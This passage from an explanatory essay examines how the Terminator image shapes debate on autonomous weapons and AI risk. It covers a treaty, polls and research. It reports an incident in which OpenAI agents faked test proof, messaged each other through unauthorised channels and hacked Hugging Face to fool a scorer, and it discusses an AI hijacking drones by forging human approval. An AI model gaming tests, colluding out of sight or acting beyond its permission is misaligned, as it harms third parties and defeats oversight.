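In a November 2026 statement on the outcome, quoted by ABC Color, the Red Cross argued that rules have become more urgent because AI systems are showing that they can act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. This worry about misaligned AI is a little closer to the films than the campaign's older arguments about farmers and responsibility, which don't involve it. Both arguments lead to a demand for human control over the use of force, but they might lead to different treaties, because a rule that keeps a weapon working as intended away from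 civilians is of little use against an AI that breaks rules.

### What a treaty could prevent

A treaty could help most in the scenario where a person directs the robots, by making the weapons scarcer. The UN human rights office has warned that without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get. A ban could cut off the supply of factory-made weapons even to terrorists, who don't sign treaties, as Stuart Russell argued about small drones.

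Like the convention's protocols, the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so Russia could have let others write a protocol and stayed out. Its objection makes more sense as an attempt to prevent a norm that would embarrass it later. Other governments could still act without Russia. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out during the talks that states can finish a treaty in 15 months, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as an alternative forum.

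The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is a mixed precedent. A group of countries negotiated it outside the convention after the convention's members had agreed only on restrictions. More than 160 countries joined, and production and trade fell sharply. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia announced that they were leaving because they feared an invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure in wartime, which is probably when it would matter most.

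Inspectors would also have a harder job than with mines. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can have exactly the same hardware as one that doesn't. An army could follow the rules for years, then remove the approval step with a single software update on the day a war began. Rules about hardware would be easier to check. States could forbid combinations such as a camera that recognises people and an explosive charge on a drone too small for any other target, but photographers buy the same cameras and motors.

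A treaty would give people only limited protection from a ruler who turned robots on them. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and similar disturbances, so a new protocol might not apply to a president who sent armed robots against demonstrators. He would probably still be breaking human rights law. Even if the protocol did apply, he could comply with a rule on human authorisation by giving the order himself. Using human soldiers against a crowd requires many people to agree, which protects the crowd, but none of the texts in Geneva dealt with that safeguard.

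If an AI is the attacker, a treaty has no influence on it, since a misaligned AI is not a party to the treaty and cannot be shamed or sanctioned. The treaty could only limit what weapons the AI could find. An AI that broke into a fleet of drones could change software that waited for human approval, or forge the approval, but it would gain little if a person had to close a switch by hand before each drone could fire. A treaty requirement for human control would therefore help against an AI only if engineers built that control into the machine in a form that software could not bypass. This is a much stricter requirement than the one the United States and Russia removed in September.

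Even a very strict treaty would not address the worst parts of most takeover stories. It would not cover pathogens or unarmed factory robots. It also would not cover the nuclear missiles Skynet used on the first day, because the convention deals only with conventional weapons.

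## The Terminator image in public debate

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly avoid comparisons with *The Terminator*, but executives, generals, diplomats and headline writers often make them. In July 2026, news spread that AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken into another company's computers without being told to, and some people called the day the news spread "Skynet Day".

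### Skynet Day

The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder, probably an autonomous AI system, had got into some of its internal data. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack, according to IDM's *OpenAI's models autonomously hacked a tech startup*. The Associated Press story *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (WTOP News, 2026) dates Skynet Day to 22 July. The date therefore marks the publicity rather than the attack, which began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day.

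OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. In August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which traces the attack back to a test.

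OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises. In each, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back data as proof. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck with those began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them used it.

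Within hours the agents had worked out how to fake the proof. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to get around.

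Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the investigation, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These findings about motive are plausible but not certain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But they had the written reasoning of the agents they were investigating, which is better evidence of motive than outsiders normally get.

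| | Skynet | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To survive, by exterminating people | To pass a test |
| What it attacked with | Nuclear missiles, then robots | Software |
| Who acted | One system | Hundreds of agents working together |
| Permission | Its operators had put it in charge of the weapons | The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| End of the attack | After decades of war | Within days, once many agents' runs had ended |

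The attack involved no robots and no known aim of harming anyone, so it is a poor match for the film. It is much closer to Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, which also attacked something its makers had never listed as a target, because doing so would help its score. Like Skynet, the systems acted beyond their permission in a way their makers did not anticipate. The attack is also a real example of many agents acting as one party, which is part of the second condition for a Terminator scenario, though these agents had no dangerous machines to control.

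Logan Graham, who leads a team at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in AI, told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". Other people quoted by WTOP News took it as a reason to build better defences. Neither view depends on an AI turning against humanity, as Skynet does.

### Warnings from Musk and Cameron

On 22 January 2026, six months before Skynet Day, Elon Musk told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, that people need to be very careful with AI and robotics. "We don't want to find ourselves in a James Cameron movie," he said, and named *The Terminator*. In the forum's transcript, the warning takes up a few sentences in the middle of a passage promoting AI and robots. Musk had just said that they were the only way to give everyone a high standard of living, and he went on to promise an enormous expansion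 of the world economy.

A Reuters report in BusinessWorld (2026) adds that Musk expected robots to outnumber people eventually and that he and his interviewer joked about the films. Musk may well have been sincere, since people sometimes fear what they are building, but "be very careful" is compatible with almost any policy, including making robots as fast as possible. He had been more specific the previous October, when he worried about who would control his "robot army" if shareholders removed him.

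Cameron's warnings are a little different from his film. In 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that "the weaponization of AI is the biggest danger", because it leaves no way to de-escalate. He was worried about people choosing to put AI into weapons, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AI never turned on its owners. Two armies whose machines respond to each other within seconds might fight a war that neither government wanted. In a 2024 video he returned to the film and said that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing".

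The AP story says that Cameron did warn us and that his screenplay now looks more like a forecast. But the idea for the film is said to have come to him in a fever caused by food poisoning, and the writer doubts that he meant it as a warning. The forecast is also not very impressive. The sequel predicted a nuclear war in 1997, which did not happen. The part that came true in 2026, that a machine might do something its makers did not expect, was already the plot of Čapek's play in 1920.

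In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, gave the image a more precise meaning when he spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant that machines might become able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on any rules. He imagined a state or another actor using such machines against its enemies, so the machines would still be obeying someone. Ten years later the Geneva talks had still not produced those rules.

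The warning can be given without the film. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) quotes his test for "too powerful" AI, which is whether it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. This test is more useful than Musk's remark because it names two behaviours that people could look for. OpenAI's agents had shown the first behaviour two months before Türk's speech.

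### China's accusation

Governments have also cited the film to criticise each other. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked China's defence ministry about American pressure on technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and about the US military's use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a loss of control. In the ministry's English version, he added that the dystopia of *The Terminator* "could one day come true".

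*China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by Citizen Digital, connects the remark with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It also mentions that the Pentagon had cleared Musk's AI system, Grok, for use in a classified setting. Less than two months earlier, Musk had said at Davos that nobody wanted to live in *The Terminator*.

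Jiang's answer combines the two versions of the scenario. He complains that a government is using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, which is a deliberate use of machines under human control, and then turns to a film in which the machine is under nobody's control. He skips several steps between the two. An AI that suggests targets would have to gain control of weapons and then choose an attack that its operators did not want.

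The missing steps are conceivable. An army pleased with its targeting software might trust it with more tasks, as the government in *Terminator 2* does after its pilotless bombers succeed. But this applies to every army that uses AI, including China's.

The English and Chinese versions of the text published by China's defence ministry mention the same film but differ slightly in what they commit to. The English version is firmer, saying that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version has no such sentence. It says only that people should remain in charge of military uses of AI, which could allow a commander to approve a general plan and leave the individual strikes to machines.

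Individuals also make such accusations. Israel's army has used an AI system called Lavender that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The army says that its analysts examine the targets independently before a strike. A Reddit user wrote of Lavender that Skynet had arrived with "a pleasant name". The objection to Lavender is serious, but it is nearly the opposite of the objection to Skynet, because the army was using the software to do what the army intended.

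### "Forget the Terminator"

A third use of the film is to tell people to stop thinking about it. In *Forget the Terminator*, published in the British magazine *The New World* on 27 October, Muir (2026) argues that dangerous AI weapons are already here and look nothing like those in the films. He thinks the change is more dangerous because it has been gradual.

Muir's main example is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. People sent the drone towards the station, but its onboard software made the final choice of what to hit. The drone crashed and exploded, killing three people. Muir calls this the first documented case in which a fully AI-guided Russian drone killed civilians.

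If the investigators' account is right, this is a clearer case than the Kargu-2 in Libya, because they examined the drone and found a targeting system trained to recognise particular units and structures. But it doesn't show that a machine picked out three people to kill. The drone crashed, so the victims may have died because the software failed or because the drone was damaged. A person also directed the attack, since somebody in the Russian forces chose the petrol station.

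Muir also describes software that recommends targets to people, and says such systems were part of the process that led to an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed 120 children. Robot armies, however, are not yet possible. He quotes the view that a "Terminator-type thing" would probably need major advances in steering, hydraulics and compact power sources. He says videos of humanoids running and dancing are stage-managed, and that the robots are far from being machines an army could drop on a battlefield with an order to kill the enemy. In US Army trials in September, a humanoid missed a bucket with a shovel, which supports his view.

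Despite its title, the article is not reassuring. Muir dismisses the metal skeleton to draw attention to cheap chips and cameras. This works well as an argument about current wars, but Muir says little about whether AI might later act against its owners. A reader could accept everything Muir says about hydraulics and still worry about agents like OpenAI's, which didn't need hydraulics.

Others dismiss the catastrophe itself. Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of Russia's foreign ministry, told a forum in Moscow in October 2026 that she disagreed with apocalyptic forecasts about AI. *Algunos países utilizan tecnologías de la IA para ejercer control ideológico* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Noticias Latam, reports that she attributed the spread of such theories to chatbots becoming part of most people's daily lives. She added that nothing terrible or irreparable had happened.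 That is true of human extinction, but it would be true before any extinction, so it is a weak argument against the risk.

### How a question became a headline

In November 2026 a report was circulating that a United Nations official, Isabel de Sola Criado, had urged humanity to prepare for a Terminator scenario. She heads a coordination unit in the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies. The report came from the same Moscow forum, held from 8 to 10 October, and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti carried her remarks.

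Somebody had asked her whether algorithms might rebel as they do in *The Terminator*. She declined to give an opinion because she is not a scientist, but said that people should be ready in the face of uncertainty and have a plan in case something goes wrong. The Russian newspaper Vzglyad said in its headline that the UN had called for readiness for the film's scenario. The Russian news site 360 went further, reporting that she had called for readiness for an AI uprising against people.

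The question put to de Sola Criado mentioned robots, but the headlines attributed the idea to her. They also made it sound as if she expected an uprising, although she had refused to say whether one was likely. An accurate headline, such as "UN official says emergency plans are sensible", would have been dull and probably forgotten by November. The story of Hamilton's drone spread in a similar way, as people repeated it without the words "in simulation".

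The film led to a misleading headline, but it also prompted a reasonable proposal from her. She said that people need a technical way to stop such systems in an emergency, and 360 reports that she spoke of a "red telephone" for reaching someone who could stop everything.

Journalists also use the film's title as a label for any AI catastrophe. On 5 October Euronews published an interview with the AI expert Reinhard Karger about how realistic an AI apocalypse was, under the heading "The 'Terminator' scenario". It ran in several languages, and the Portuguese version used the film's Portuguese title. Readers everywhere know roughly what the label means. But most written accounts of an AI takeover depend on disease, and someone told to expect the Terminator may not think of a disease made in a laboratory.

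The robot industry has used the image too. EngineAI sells a humanoid called the T800, the same model number as Schwarzenegger's character. A T800 controlled by a human operator fought a person in an exhibition match in the United States.

### What surveys have found

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey experiment of Americans to test whether films like *The Terminator* change opinions. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger among science fiction fans. Reminding people of such films just before asking their opinion had much less effect.

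The first result could mean that the films turn people against these weapons, or that people who already dislike the idea of such weapons enjoy films about them. Both explanations are possible because Young and Carpenter did not control which films people had watched. They could assign the reminder at random, and its weak effect suggests that mentioning "Terminator" in a speech will not change many minds. The effect may be weak because nearly everyone already has the film in mind.

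The situation in which an army would use the weapons seems to affect opinion more. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments that varied what Americans read about autonomous weapons before they answered. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

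Horowitz's result suggests that Jiang's accusation was risky even from China's point of view. Warning that a rival is building terminators may frighten the rival's critics, but it can also persuade people that their own country needs some. American officials could have the same effect at home by talking about Chinese drones.

Opinion polls usually ask the question without any such context. Ipsos, a polling company, has asked it several times for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots:

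| Year of the poll | Countries | Opposed to using autonomous weapons in war |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26 | 61% |
| 2020 | 28 | 62% |

The 2020 poll covered nearly 19,000 people, of whom 21% supported using the weapons and 17% were unsure. When Ipsos asked opponents what concerned them, about two thirds said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said nobody would be accountable. The campaign also makes both arguments, and neither is about machines rebelling.

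The question described the weapons as able to choose and attack targets without human intervention, but did not mention an enemy that already had them or soldiers whose lives they might save. Some of the 62% would probably have answered differently if it had, judging by Horowitz's evidence. The polls are good evidence that most people dislike the idea, but weaker evidence that they would still oppose the weapons during a war.

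A later American poll has a similar limit. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults whether the government should use AI to determine the target of a military strike; 48% said it never should, 24% said it should be allowed to, and 28% were not sure. The question is about AI that helps an army choose targets, as Lavender does. A person could support such software and still fear an AI like Skynet, or oppose the software without having that fear.

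### Consciousness, malice and metal bodies

Many AI researchers complain that the Terminator image misleads people into thinking that AI can be dangerous only if it becomes conscious, hates people or has a humanoid body.

The complaint about consciousness is right. The sequel gives the exact minute Skynet becomes self-aware, and its attack follows almost at once, so a viewer could easily conclude that self-awareness is the danger. OpenAI's agents had a test to pass, and some of them could not pass it honestly. That explains what they did, whether or not they were conscious. Someone waiting for a machine to become conscious could therefore overlook much better warning signs.

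The awakening also gives a false idea of timing. Skynet goes from obedience to nuclear war within a morning. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. People therefore had weeks to notice the agents breaking smaller rules.

The complaint about malice does not really fit the film. Skynet attacks its operators to stop them from switching it off, which is close to how Omohundro's chess-playing robot behaves. Skynet's plan to exterminate everybody is extreme, but Reese explains it as a judgement about threats. The impression of hatred comes mostly from the films' imagery, such as the red eyes and crushed skulls.

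Serious arguments that AI is dangerous don't depend on AI hating humans either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the arguments about AI's risks and effects that guests made on the Lex Fridman interview podcast between 2018 and 2026. Of the 1,943 conclusions they collected, 209 concerned existential risk: 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then grouped the reasoning on each side by the mechanism it relied on.

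Twelve pessimistic speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Pessimists also commonly argued that the technology would develop faster than people could supervise it. Ten optimistic speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Less often, optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution.

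That last argument would be a strong reply to anyone who thought AI would hate us, but it is a weaker reply to the pessimists on the podcast, who imagine a superintelligence that is indifferent to people. The July attack is also modest evidence against the argument. In it, 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test, even though they had not evolved, nobody had designed them to attack it, and they may not have had a drive to survive.

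In the podcast study, Fridman's guests are not a fair sample of experts, still less of the public. Language models also did nearly all the sorting, although two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. The study's most helpful finding is that the two sides disagree much more about what will happen and what causes what than about current facts or values. For example, the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually, with countermeasures improving at the same rate. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps changing itself, and that there would be no second chance after a failure. The Terminator image, whether used seriously or as a joke, does not help anyone choose between these views.

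The complaint about bodies is the most clearly correct as a description of what people remember. They remember the robots more than the missiles, although Skynet has no body and its missiles do most of the killing. WTOP News, explaining the comparison to its readers, describes Skynet as sending "an army of cyborgs" back in time, though in the first two films it sends one at a time.

People who make this mistake and expect humanoids may look at the US Army's trials and conclude that the danger is decades away, even though drones already kill people and programs have already escaped control. Remembering the film more accurately may correct the mistake.

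### Whether the image distracts from present harms

Another complaint is that talk of killer machines draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. According to Koçak and colleagues, critics who make this complaint see misinformation and lost jobs as more imminent and serious risks. They argue that people have limited time and capacity for worry, and that the prospect of a spectacular future disaster will take up too much of both.

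Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less worried about the harm AI does now. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, some read about its effects on society today, such as bias, and others read about its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

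The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. So worrying about one AI risk does not seem to reduce worry about another, at least over the few minutes that such an experiment lasts. This fits the Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked about military strikes, in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

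This is the best evidence available against the complaint, and the sample is large. But it tests headlines, not films. It also measures what individuals say, while the complaint is partly about institutions, which have fixed amounts of time and money. If a parliamentary committee spends four of its ten days of AI hearings on extinction, it has only six left for subjects such as hiring software, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show how committees and editors behave, and they could neglect present harms even if their voters and readers were still worried about them.

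Some public figures raise both killer robots and other concerns about AI. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in Geneva about children's safety, the power used by data centres and the gap between rich and poor countries. He then named military AI, and "killer robots" in particular, as his biggest concern. Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026) also quotes him as saying that institutions built for machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide". One speech proves little about what governments focus on.

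The complaint is also mistaken about killer machines belonging to the future. Muir's drone killed three people at a petrol station in 2026, and the argument over Lavender is about people who are already dead. In debates about autonomous weapons, the image of a humanoid robot that does not exist yet is more likely to distract people from existing drones than from other subjects.

### What the film gets across

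The argument for using the film is that hundreds of millions of people already know its story, in which engineers give a computer a job, the computer does something else, and they try to switch it off too late. By contrast, the METR report on the July attack is long and full of terms such as "scorer" and "transcript", and few people outside the field will read it. Anyone who wants to explain loss of control to a voter or a senator can start with the film and correct the details afterwards.

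The story also illustrates the question that divides the experts, which Koçak and colleagues describe as whether AI is a product whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process whose abilities and failures they cannot fully foresee. Skynet's builders were not villains. They had good reasons to trust the system, and discovered too late that they could not predict what it would do. The story explains how people might lose control better than many news reports do.

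The film is a good starting point only if somebody then corrects the details. Musk at Davos and Jiang in Beijing only mentioned the title. Selva went on to discuss the missing rules and de Sola Criado the missing switch, though the headlines left out her useful point. Young and Carpenter found that reminders had only a weak effect, which suggests that mentioning the title alone achieves little.

In Cameron's story, Skynet's operators see it become self-aware and panic within minutes. But ten days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's announcement that its agents were responsible, and by then the attack was over. An emergency hotline would not have helped in July unless somebody had known to use it.
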